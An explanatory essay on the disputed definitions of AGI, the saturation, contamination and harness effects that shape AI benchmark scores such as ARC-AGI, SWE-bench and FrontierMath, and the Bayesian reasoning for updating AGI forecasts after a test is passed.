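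In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately agreed to define AGI as systems capable of earning about $100 billion in profit. An accountant could check that figure. But profit depends on competition as well as ability, so a narrow product with no competitors might earn that much while a generally intelligent system in a crowded market might not.

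In October 2025, OpenAI announced that, under a revised agreement with Microsoft, an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* reports that the companies would continue sharing revenue until the panel verified AGI, and that Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's rights to models and products no longer depended on AGI. They ran through 2032 and included models built after AGI.

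In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement, quoted in the programmer Willison's history of the clause, that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had been achieved were unchanged. On 27 April they replaced the clause with a fixed date in 2032. *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead* (Field, 2026) describes the new deal as even less exclusive than the old one, so the companies had other things to renegotiate, and the clause's removal does not prove that a panel would have failed. Still, two well-advised companies first took the decision away from an interested party and then removed the need for one by setting a date. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called AGI "not a super-useful term".

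### The argument in *Nature*

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (February 2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that it does. The group, two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist, starts from a common informal definition of a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, sets out the main steps of their argument. They say that people credit one another with intelligence on the basis of conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head. They accept that no single test settles the matter, but hold that evidence accumulates, and that demanding more of a machine than of a person would be a bias in favour of humans.

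Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers of difficulty, as Johnson recounts for the University of California. The lowest tier is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and the third is revolutionary scientific discovery. They think the best language models have reached the first two tiers. Hardly any humans reach the third, so it cannot be a requirement for general intelligence.

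They answer several objections by pointing to a human or imagined case that people would call intelligent. They argue that an oracle that only answered questions could be intelligent, so current models could be too, even though they rarely act unless asked. They also argue that needing far more data than a child doesn't make a model less intelligent, just as taking ten years to master chess instead of one doesn't make someone a weaker player.

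In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, an extended version of their reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that a system's behaviour on tests does not establish general intelligence, for two reasons. First, success on tests does not carry over to less tidy conditions, partly because developers train their systems on the tests or on similar material. Researchers can check this by using tasks that nobody prepared the models for. Second, very different processes can produce the same answer, and only some of them amount to judgement or understanding, a claim that no amount of good behaviour could refute.

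The best example from Quattrociocchi and colleagues mixes the two reasons. In one experiment, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources and often reached the same verdict. When the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgment, while the models gave confident answers anyway. Quattrociocchi and colleagues present this as a hidden difference in process, but it showed up in behaviour once somebody tested the right cases. The experiment therefore supports wider testing at least as much as it supports giving up on behavioural evidence.

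The philosopher Tim Maudlin argued more sharply that process matters in the comments at Daily Nous. He describes a table that lists a suitable reply to every possible message. A machine that merely looked up replies in it would pass any typed test, and nobody would call it intelligent. The table would not fit in the visible universe, but Maudlin uses it to argue that intelligence cannot consist of correct output. He adds that people trust behaviour in other humans because they already know that other humans work much as they do. He argues that knowing how a language model was built is further evidence, and that using this evidence is not bias. Chen and colleagues need the opposite premise, that a system's construction matters little once its behaviour is good and varied enough.

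Quattrociocchi and colleagues also accuse their opponents of redefining AGI. They say the term originally meant robust and flexible competence across many environments, and they object to later definitions based on test scores or economic work. But the economic sense is as old as the term. *Position: Levels of AGI* traces the term to a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud, who described systems usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. Gubrud's wording is little help to Chen and colleagues, however, because present systems cannot take over nearly every such job. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about their article, criticizes them for moving from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the two were the same.

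Marcus also signed Hendrycks's definition, under which a system that could do everything on the list would be AGI regardless of how it worked inside. The two positions are compatible if he thinks a broad examination by hand is much harder to game than the benchmarks companies usually report. In that case, his disagreement with Chen and colleagues is mostly about how good the existing evidence is, and better tests could narrow it, but no test would resolve Maudlin's disagreement.

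### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, called the release the beginning of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, head of Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, points out that neither man gave a definition, test or threshold. Both lead companies that profit from excitement about AI, which is a reason to look for better evidence than their word.

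OpenAI reports that Astra solved 97.6 percent of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, and 72.6 percent of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a system can operate a computer. Together with its results on unfamiliar games, these scores show wide coverage for a single system, but its performance is uneven. Astra scored 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. The AGI Society checked Astra against a long list of tests that researchers have proposed and found that nobody had tried the model on some of the abilities involved.

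The best argument that systems like Astra qualify as AGI is that the term requires generality, which they easily have, rather than a particular level of skill. It comes from Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who thinks that AGI arrived years earlier. He and Peter Norvig made that claim in 2023 in Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, which compared the language models of the time to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer, although it was slow and unreliable by later standards. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* reports that Agüera y Arcas now describes generality and skill as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator has superhuman skill in a narrow area, while early language models were general despite being clumsy, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things for which nobody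 had specifically trained them.

His critics do not accept that breadth is enough. Joscha Bach, who promoted the idea of AGI before companies took it up, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to consume the whole internet or use so much computing power. He expects it to be more compact than a person and to learn better from less reading. That standard is coherent but higher than human ability, so a system could match people at every task and still fail it. Ben Goertzel, another early advocate, says that Astra does nothing he could not do himself, only faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Goertzel's first complaint matters little by Hendrycks's standard of a well-educated adult. The lack of a creative spark would matter if creativity means solving kinds of problem the model has never met.

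Marcus answered Huang with a test that he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage had agreed on less than two years earlier. It had ten very different tasks, and they said that success at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality. A fixed list prevents either side from changing the standard after seeing the results, but it binds only those who accepted it beforehand. Even ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, warns that a near-perfect score on its benchmark does not prove AGI.

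It is also unclear which system people should be judging. Within days of the release, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to a famous open problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. An unreleased model produced the proof, and Astra helped to formalise and verify it. The AGI Society notes that a result achieved by several systems together is not evidence about any one of them. Metaculus wrote its "unified" rule for much the same reason. But someone who mainly wants to know how soon AI will change science has little reason to care how many models contributed.

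### Why agreement becomes harder as systems improve

A definition can become less clear as the thing it describes gets closer. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving explains this by comparing AGI with a drive to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. From far away, "the Bay Area" is a clear enough destination that everyone in the car agrees on the direction. Near the edge, they can reasonably argue about whether a particular suburb counts.

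Toner similarly describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas that was useful while every AI system was far outside it. Today's systems meet some people's definitions but fall well short of others, so they are inside the cloud. The cloud is wide because AI has progressed unevenly. If AI had advanced evenly, say from schoolchild to graduate, it might have met most definitions at around the same time. Instead, years may pass between AI meeting the first definition and the last.

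Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to change the economy slowly, doubt that AGI is a definite point that AI development could reach. In *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, they argue that its arrival would not be obvious because it would mark no sudden change in AI systems or their effects on the world. In their view, if a company announced that it had built AGI, by whatever definition, businesses and governments would have no particular reason to act.

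The response to Astra fits this general claim quite well. The president of a leading AI company said AGI was here, and people mostly argued about the word. Before April, a formal declaration by OpenAI could at least have triggered a review under its contract with Microsoft. But the episode is weak evidence for the claim, because anyone who thinks Astra falls short of AGI would also have expected little to happen.

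The two explanations differ on whether the dispute over AGI should fade. Irving compares reaching AGI to driving into the Bay Area. People who drive far enough in stop arguing about whether they have arrived, and by this comparison the dispute should fade once systems meet even the strict definitions. Narayanan and Kapoor give no reason to expect such a point. Toner's advice to say which event would change things, and why, works in either case. Her examples include AI research that runs without people, and AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. The AI Futures Project already takes this approach by forecasting dates for an automated coder, and people can disagree about such a date without first agreeing on what intelligence is.

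## How benchmarks are built, passed, corrected and replaced

People can build a benchmark without agreeing on what AGI is. They need tasks, a scoring rule and, in practice, some evidence that present AI systems do badly, because a test that every model passes cannot rank them. Once the test is out, developers work to do well on it, and scores rise. Researchers who examine the remaining failures find wrong answers in the answer key and tasks whose scoring rejects good solutions. Others find test questions in the models' training data (contamination). Eventually the test saturates, and someone publishes a harder one.

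Sarma and colleagues say that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tried to measure how common saturation is, using 60 text-based benchmarks. For each one, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the gap's standard error, which is roughly how far chance could move it. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the result of that division, so the index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with its standard error. They rated 29 of the 60 as highly or very highly saturated, meaning an index of at least 0.7.

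That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues handled test size. To stop a few enormous tests from distorting the results, they treated each test as if it had only the square root of its real number of questions. If the best model scores 92 percent on a 400-question test and the fifth-best scores 90 percent, the index is 0.95 (very high) when the test is treated as 20 questions, but 0.38 (moderate) when all 400 are counted. When they redid the calculation with full test sizes, the benchmarks kept nearly the same order, but fewer than one in five stayed in the same band. The order is therefore more trustworthy than the claim that nearly half are saturated. The index can also be high when the top models all do equally badly.

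Older and smaller tests tended to be more saturated. If leaked questions were the main problem, tests with private questions should be less saturated. There was no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to show much.

### Why a harder test starts near zero

In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 tasks, the best model passes 600. A designer who wants a harder test draws it at random from the 400 tasks the model fails, so the model scores 0 percent on it. The next model passes 700 of the 1,000, including the same 600. It has gained 100 of the 400 failed tasks, so it scores about 25 percent on the new test. The gain on that test is about 25 points, while the gain on the whole pool is 10 points.

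When the new test comes out, people can truthfully report that models still fail, and a year later that progress has been very fast. The designer built both results into the test by choosing those 400 tasks. Each additional task a model passes raises its score two and a half times as much on the new test as it would on the whole pool. If the first model had passed 900 tasks and the designer had drawn from the other 100, each would raise the score ten times as much, so the exaggeration grows as models improve.

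Scores can rise by luck even without a better model. Suppose 100 of the 400 failures were tasks that the first model gets right half the time but happened to get wrong. The same model would then pass about 50 of every 400 tasks on the new test and score around 12 percent.

The remaining hard tasks may still matter most for AGI, but a score on them measures the share of those tasks that models can do, not the share of all relevant tasks.

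### The three versions of ARC-AGI

François Chollet released ARC-AGI-1 in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills, because he thought machines had been doing well on other tests by memorising. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old answers should not help.

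The table's early scores come from the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The later ones come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Version | Released | Task | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Find the rule behind a few pairs of grids | About 20% (contest winner, 2020) | 97.5% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |
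| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | The same, with several rules or steps at once | 24% (contest winner, 2025) | 90.4% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Work out how to win an unfamiliar game | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, at launch) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

Scores on the first version stayed low for about five years, while language models improved greatly at other things. According to the foundation, models that answer straight away still do poorly on it. Scores rose once developers built reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids but used harder puzzles, which took people about 300 seconds each instead of 30. ARC Prize reported in December 2025 that the best commercial model scored 37.6 percent, and within eight months the record was above 90 percent.

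ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to experiment. For each level, the foundation divides the number of moves in a human baseline by the number the system needed, then squares the result. A score of 25 percent can therefore mean that a system finished every level in twice as many moves as the baseline, or that it matched the baseline on levels that carry a quarter of the total weight and finished none of the others.

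The foundation says that humans can solve 100 percent of the games because it gave each game to ten people and kept only those that at least two of them completed. A typical person may score lower. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester would score 48 percent on the 25 public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but it used published logs that others can check. If the estimate is right, Astra's 62.7 percent on the harder private games is better than the average tester's score on the easier public ones.

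### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

ARC Prize published a second score for Astra, 99.9 percent, on the same day. The scores differ because of the harness, the software through which a model receives tasks, keeps notes and makes moves. The standard harness is the same for every company's models, and it carries forward only the notes a model writes. The second harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarises long histories so they fit in the model's memory.

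Memory mattered more than reasoning effort in these runs. Even with its reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7 percent with the adapter, far above its best result on the standard harness. OpenAI had noticed with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, that the official harness at the time threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped its oldest messages once the history grew too long, so the model had to work out the game repeatedly. When OpenAI changed those two settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

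ARC Prize defends the standard harness on the grounds that it allows a fair comparison between companies and that a future AGI should manage under those conditions. Chollet has accepted part of OpenAI's case. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he rejects harnesses that contain knowledge about the test but allows general settings that every paying developer can use. The 99.9 percent is legitimate by that rule, as a measure of what Astra can do with its memory intact. The 62.7 percent shows how Astra compares with other companies' models when all of them use the same basic tools.

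Mixing the two produces a false comparison. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had run on the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 percent on that harness, which is still an eightfold rise in a few months.

The choice of harness can change which model ranks first. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports December results in which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with an adapter. On the standard harness, it scored 70.3 percent, behind Claude Fable 5.2 at 81.2 percent.

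### Goodhart's law and construct validity

According to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. In AI this can happen without any cheating. The foundation describes how a developer could target the first two versions of ARC-AGI this way. A model would invent similar puzzles, solve them, check its solutions with a program and train on the successful reasoning, repeating the process millions of times. The test questions could stay secret throughout, but by the end hardly any would be new to the model in the way Chollet intended.

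The foundation believes that something like this has happened, intentionally or not. It cites a case in which Google's Gemini 3 model, given a grid of plain numbers, wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. This is the correct ARC colour code, and the prompt had not mentioned colours or ARC. The model had therefore learned from ARC material, but the case does not show how much of its score depended on that.

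A second test of the same skill gives a better measure. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and the model scored 30.2 percent on that benchmark, against around 20 percent for the company's Fable models. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games run by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 scored 43.4 and was statistically level with Fable 5. The Decoder reports that its gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was also much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. We would expect these results if Anthropic had trained the model on games like those in ARC-AGI-3. But the two tests also differ in other ways, Anthropic has not explained the ARC-AGI-3 gain, and ARC Prize attributes it to better reasoning.

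The foundation keeps specially built harnesses off its official leaderboard to discourage this kind of targeting. It hired researchers to build some around three public games and then tried them on the rest. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a version of one game but stayed at 0 on another. This shows that handmade strategies carry over very unevenly. The foundation goes further and concludes that such harnesses work only on games their builders have seen, but neither of these two games is among the three it names as the builders' targets.

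A test has construct validity if it measures the ability that people say it measures. In *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), the technology company Cognizant reports training a model from scratch on ARC puzzles. The model has 75 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, compared with many billions in leading language models. Training and testing took a little over four hours on one chip. The model solved about 76 percent of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 but only about 17 percent of those in ARC-AGI-2, and it can do nothing except ARC puzzles.

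A system with almost no general intelligence can therefore score 76 percent on ARC-AGI-1. Cognizant is describing its own work on a public set of puzzles, so the exact figure deserves some caution, but even a much lower one would support the point. A defender of the test can reasonably reply that Chollet meant it for systems that nobody had prepared for it. The meaning of a score then depends on how the developer trained the model, which companies rarely disclose.

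### SWE-bench and the faults in its tests

SWE-bench tests whether a model can repair real software. The model receives a description of a fault and the surrounding code, and it succeeds if its repair passes automated tests that it cannot see. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks that software developers had checked for fairness. The best result at the time was about 33 percent. OpenAI reported 74.9 percent for GPT-5 a year later, and Anthropic reported 80.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

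Progress on SWE-bench Verified then nearly stopped. Akhtar and colleagues use it as an example of a plateau caused by the test rather than by models reaching the limit of their ability. In an audit published in February 2026, OpenAI examined 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4 percent of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. A model that failed all of those tasks and solved every other one would score around 84 percent, only slightly above the record.

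The audit cannot show how common faults are in the other 362 tasks, because OpenAI chose to audit tasks that models tended to fail. Faulty tasks make up a growing share of those failures as models learn to solve the sound ones. Near the end of a benchmark's life, a large share of the remaining failures may therefore be due to the designers' mistakes.

OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks in training. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) had tested for signs of this by giving models only the description of a fault, without the code, and asking which file contained the fault. Models named the right file for up to 76 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but for at most 53 percent of tasks from projects outside SWE-bench. A model can often infer a file's name from the description, which would explain the 53 percent, but the extra 23 points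 suggest memory. The models may have remembered the projects in general, which are popular and widely discussed, rather than the test's own tasks. In either case, the score exaggerates how well they would do on unfamiliar code.

Contamination and faulty tests make each other worse. A test may reject a good repair because it checks for a detail missing from the description, and a model that has memorized the official repair can supply that detail. Scores above 84 percent would therefore be possible on SWE-bench Verified, but they could reflect memorization as much as skill.

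Scale AI released a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, in September 2025. It uses code whose licences discourage companies from training on it, and private code from start-ups. GPT-5, which had scored 74.9 percent on Verified the month before, scored 23.3 percent on Pro. Part of the difference came from the harness and part from longer tasks. Because the model was the same, a chart that joined the two tests' scores into one line would show a drop in ability that did not happen.

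### FrontierMath Tier 4

Mathematicians wrote the FrontierMath problems for Epoch AI, each with a definite answer that a computer can check and that is very hard to guess. Those in Tier 4, the hardest part, can take a specialist weeks. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best system solved about 5 percent of the original 50 problems when Epoch released them in July 2025. The AGI Society reports that OpenAI's figure for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 was 97.6 percent.

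The two figures come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected set of 43 problems, in an update that addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. These errors could explain only a small part of the rise. If 42 percent of the original 50 Tier 4 problems were faulty and no system could get credit for them, 29 sound problems would remain. The best system of July 2025 scored 5 percent, or two or three correct answers out of 50, so it would have solved only about 7 to 10 percent of the sound problems.

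Contamination is harder to rule out, because OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems and solutions, although Epoch keeps some back. OpenAI's models have also been credited with solving problems that had no existing answer to leak. For example, OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem about networks. Such results, if independent mathematicians confirm them, will be better evidence of mathematical skill than the last few points on FrontierMath.

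Small differences in benchmark scores mean little. TNW reports that Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra. The FrontierMath score listed for a rival model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, was first 87.8 percent, then 78 and finally 83. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the model version, the harness and the run.

### Joining saturated tests on one scale

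No single test lasts long enough for a forecaster to follow progress over many years. GPT-4 scored close to zero on some of today's tests, and today's models score close to 100 percent on the tests of GPT-4's time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to link such tests, which Epoch AI uses for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

The method gives each model one number for ability and each benchmark one number for difficulty. The expected score depends on the difference between them:

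expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty)))

Here *s* is a number for each benchmark that sets how sharply scores rise with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50 percent. A computer then searches for the values of ability, difficulty and *s* that best reproduce all the models' actual scores.

Models that took more than one test make it possible to compare models that took different tests. Suppose that *s* is 1 for both an old test and a new one, and that a model scores 88 percent on the old test and 50 percent on the new one. Its ability is then two units above the old test's difficulty and equal to the new test's, so the new test is two units harder. An early model that scored 50 percent on the old test is two units below this model, and a recent one that scored 88 percent on the new test is two units above it. The early and recent models are therefore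 four units apart, although they never took the same test. This calculation requires no assumption about how fast AI improves, so the index is useful for checking whether progress has sped up.

On its index of tests, Epoch gives GPT-5 a score of 150 and GPT-6 Astra 167. Astra does better across those tests, and its 17-point lead can be compared with earlier gains. The units are arbitrary, so the scores don't mean that Astra is 11 percent more able.

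The index is least reliable when a model scores close to 100 percent on every test. In the formula above, with *s* at 1, going from 98 to 99.5 percent takes as large a gain in ability as going from 50 to 80 percent. A few errors in the answer key could hide or create a gain of that size. To prevent this, Epoch has to keep adding harder tests, and the designers of those tests choose them in the way described earlier. The method corrects for low starting scores on the new tests by rating them as more difficult, but it cannot correct for contamination or for training aimed at the tests, because these raise scores just as real ability does.

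The index also provides no information about abilities that none of its benchmarks test. In the profile by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories. If no benchmark in the index requires a model to learn something and use it days later, scores could rise for years without any improvement in that ability.

The mix of tests can change the ranking too. The research firm Artificial Analysis averages a different set of tests into an index. TNW reports that at Astra's launch, the index put Astra five points behind Fable 5.1 and level with the model Astra replaced. Within days, the firm had moved to a new version with different tests, on which Astra and Fable 5.1 tied for first.

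### What a replaced test tells a forecaster

When designers replace a test because it was faulty, forecasters should mostly become less certain. After the audit, the flat scores on SWE-bench Verified were no longer good evidence that AI was slowing down, but they weren't evidence of fast progress either, since contamination had probably inflated some of the earlier gains. Forecasters who used those scores to estimate a date need to redo the estimate with other data.

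If models have mastered research-level mathematics problems with checkable answers, people who listed such problems among the obstacles to AGI can cross them off, and those who expected this to take until the 2030s predicted it too late. How much sooner forecasters should then expect AGI depends on how much of the remaining work resembles these problems.

Sometimes a system passes a benchmark and shows that the task needed less general intelligence than its designers thought. ARC-AGI-1 is the best example, since a tiny model that can do nothing else now solves most of its public puzzles. ARC Prize made a similar mistake about its third version. It expected machines to need many more moves than people even when they won, but Astra with the adapter used fewer moves than the median person on 96 percent of levels. Such a pass is little evidence of how near AGI is, but it should make forecasters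 less sure that they can tell which tasks require general intelligence, including those models still fail. Some of those may also need less than people suppose, so these passes are not a reason to predict later dates for AGI.

Researchers can often find out which explanation applies. They can write new tasks of the same kind, which models should solve if they have mastered the skill but not if they only memorised the old answers. They can also audit the failures, as OpenAI did, and check what else the successful systems can do. More than one explanation can apply to the same benchmark. FrontierMath had a faulty answer key, but models still seem to have mastered most of what it tested.

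The ARC Prize Foundation is already working on a fourth version. According to Faisal, it plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require a system to invent new ideas. If the foundation again chooses tasks that existing models fail, the first scores will be low no matter how close AGI is.

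## How much a passed test should change a forecast, and why two people can stay apart

A passed test is evidence that AGI is near only if a pass was more likely in that case than otherwise. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the size of the change. It is easiest to use with odds. A forecaster who gives a 30 percent chance of AGI by 2035 has odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. In the form that Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, use to study how people revise their beliefs, the rule is:

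new odds = likelihood ratio × old odds

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if AGI will arrive by 2035, divided by its probability if AGI will not. A ratio above 1 raises the forecast, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

Suppose this forecaster thinks that an AI system will pass a new test with probability 0.9 if AGI is coming by 2035, and 0.6 if it is not. (These figures only illustrate the arithmetic. Nobody has measured them.) A pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5, which raises her odds to 0.64 and her forecast to 39 percent. A failure has a ratio of 0.1 / 0.4, or 0.25, which lowers her forecast to 10 percent. The same answers come from counting 1,000 imaginary cases:

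| | A system passes | No system passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2035 | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| No AGI by 2035 | 420 | 280 | 700 |
| Total | 690 | 310 | 1,000 |

AGI arrives in 270 of the 690 cases with a pass (39 percent) and in 30 of the 310 without one (10 percent).

### Why an expected pass changes little

Before the result, the forecaster has a 69 percent chance of moving to 39 percent and a 31 percent chance of moving to 10 percent. Weighted by their chances, the two average 30 percent, which is her starting forecast. The average equals her starting forecast whatever numbers she uses. *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, explains that a high probability of weak evidence in one direction is balanced by a low probability of strong evidence in the other. If she expected the result to raise her forecast on average, she would already have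 a reason to raise it.

An expected pass cannot move a forecast far. If a forecaster gave a result an 80 percent chance, seeing it can multiply her forecast by at most 1 / 0.8, or 1.25. Someone who had watched models master the first two versions of ARC-AGI might have given an 80 percent chance that one would score above 60 percent on the third by the end of 2026. When GPT-6 Astra did so, a 30 percent forecast could have risen to 37.5 percent at most. A surprising result can move a forecast much further. METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research was improbable enough under the AI Futures Project's model to justify a large revision, but a result that unlikely is also a reason to suspect the model or the measurement.

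When everyone expects AI to pass a test eventually, the date of the pass can still be informative. Suppose the forecaster sees a 50 percent chance of a pass within a year if AGI is coming by 2035, and a 10 percent chance if it is not. Her probability of AGI by 2035, initially 30 percent, rises to 68 percent if AI passes within the year and falls to 19 percent if it does not.

How far she should move also depends on whether she picked the test in advance. There are many hard tests, and the news tends to cover the ones a system has just passed. Suppose there are 20 unrelated tests, each with a 15 percent chance of a pass this year if AGI is near and a 5 percent chance if it is not. A pass on a test she chose beforehand has a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises her forecast from 30 to 56 percent. But the chance of at least one pass among the 20 is 96 percent if AGI is near and 64 percent if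 it is not, a ratio of only 1.5. If she learns only that AI has passed at least one of them, she should move from 30 to 39 percent.

The philosopher Kevin Dorst calls this principle by its usual name, the martingale property, in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*. It applies to the probability of AGI by a fixed date, so a forecaster who expects their probability to be higher next year should raise it today. The property does not apply to median dates, which can drift later just because time passes, as the Metaculus figures showed.

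### When several passes count as one

Five passes are much stronger evidence than one if the tests are independent, meaning that once we know whether AGI is near, the result of one test gives no information about the others. The forecaster can then multiply the likelihood ratios, so five passes with a ratio of 1.5 each have a combined ratio of about 7.6 and raise her forecast from 30 to 76 percent.

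Benchmarks are rarely independent. A single new training method can raise scores on all of them. If one method produced all five passes, and the last four were certain after the first whether or not AGI was near, those four add nothing and the forecast stays at 39 percent. In general, the ratio for each later pass should use the probability of that pass given the earlier ones. If the forecaster thinks, after the first pass, that each further pass has a 0.95 chance if AGI is near and a 0.9 chance if it is not, all five passes raise her forecast to 44 percent. The same five results can therefore support anything from 39 to 76 percent, depending on how strongly the passes depend on one another.

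Epoch's index sums up each model's ability in a single number, which would work badly if scores on different benchmarks did not mostly rise together. That is a reason to treat a batch of new records on similar benchmarks as little more than one result. Abilities that have not risen together, such as GPT-5's mathematics and memory in the profile by Hendrycks and colleagues, might provide more independent evidence. A forecaster would probably learn more from a pass on a demanding memory test than from another mathematics record.

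A single failure can undo most of the effect of several passes. With the original figures, four independent passes and one failure leave the forecast at 35 percent. For a system that does well on most tests but fails some easy ones, the forecast depends heavily on how likely such failures would be if AGI were near. People who think AGI could emerge from uneven systems will give these failures much less weight than people who think it could not.

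### Seventy years without AGI

Nobody has built AGI yet, and that is also evidence. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace considered a similar problem when he asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if we know only that it has risen on each of the past N days. His rule of succession gives (N + 1) / (N + 2), which amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

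In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) applies the rule to AGI. He treats each year since 1956, the usual founding date of AI research, as a failed attempt. After 64 failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1 in 66. The chance of 16 more failures is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which cancels to 65/81, so the rule gives about a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2036.

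Davidson rejects this figure because a forecaster using the rule in 1956 would have given AGI a 50 percent chance in the first year of research and a 91 percent chance within ten years. The result also depends on how long each attempt is assumed to last. If an attempt lasts a month instead of a year, the chance within the first ten years rises to 99 percent.

He replaces the rule with a formula that lets the forecaster choose a lower starting chance:

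chance next year = 1 / (N + n/v)

Here the chance of success in the first year is 1 in N, and n is the number of failed years. The remaining input, v, which Davidson calls the number of virtual successes, sets how firmly the forecaster holds the starting estimate. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, 70 failed years and v equal to 1, the chance for the next year is 1 in 370. With v equal to 10, it would be 1 in 307. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a higher v means less initial uncertainty about how hard AGI is to build, so each failure changes the estimate less.

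Someone who began with a yearly chance of 1 in 300 already expected a long wait, so seventy years of failure reduce their estimate of that chance by less than a fifth. Davidson concludes that the lack of AGI so far is not strong evidence against AGI by 2036. In his framework, anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5 percent must be relying mainly on a belief that AGI was always likely to take hundreds or thousands of years.

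Failure counts more against theories that predicted early success. Davidson describes a forecaster who gives equal weight to two theories, one implying an 80 percent chance of AGI by 2020 and the other a 1 percent chance. When 2020 ends without AGI, Bayes' rule cuts the weight on the optimistic theory from 50 to 17 percent. The missed deadlines of the 1960s should likewise discredit the ideas behind Simon's forecasts but hardly affect estimates that never depended on those ideas.

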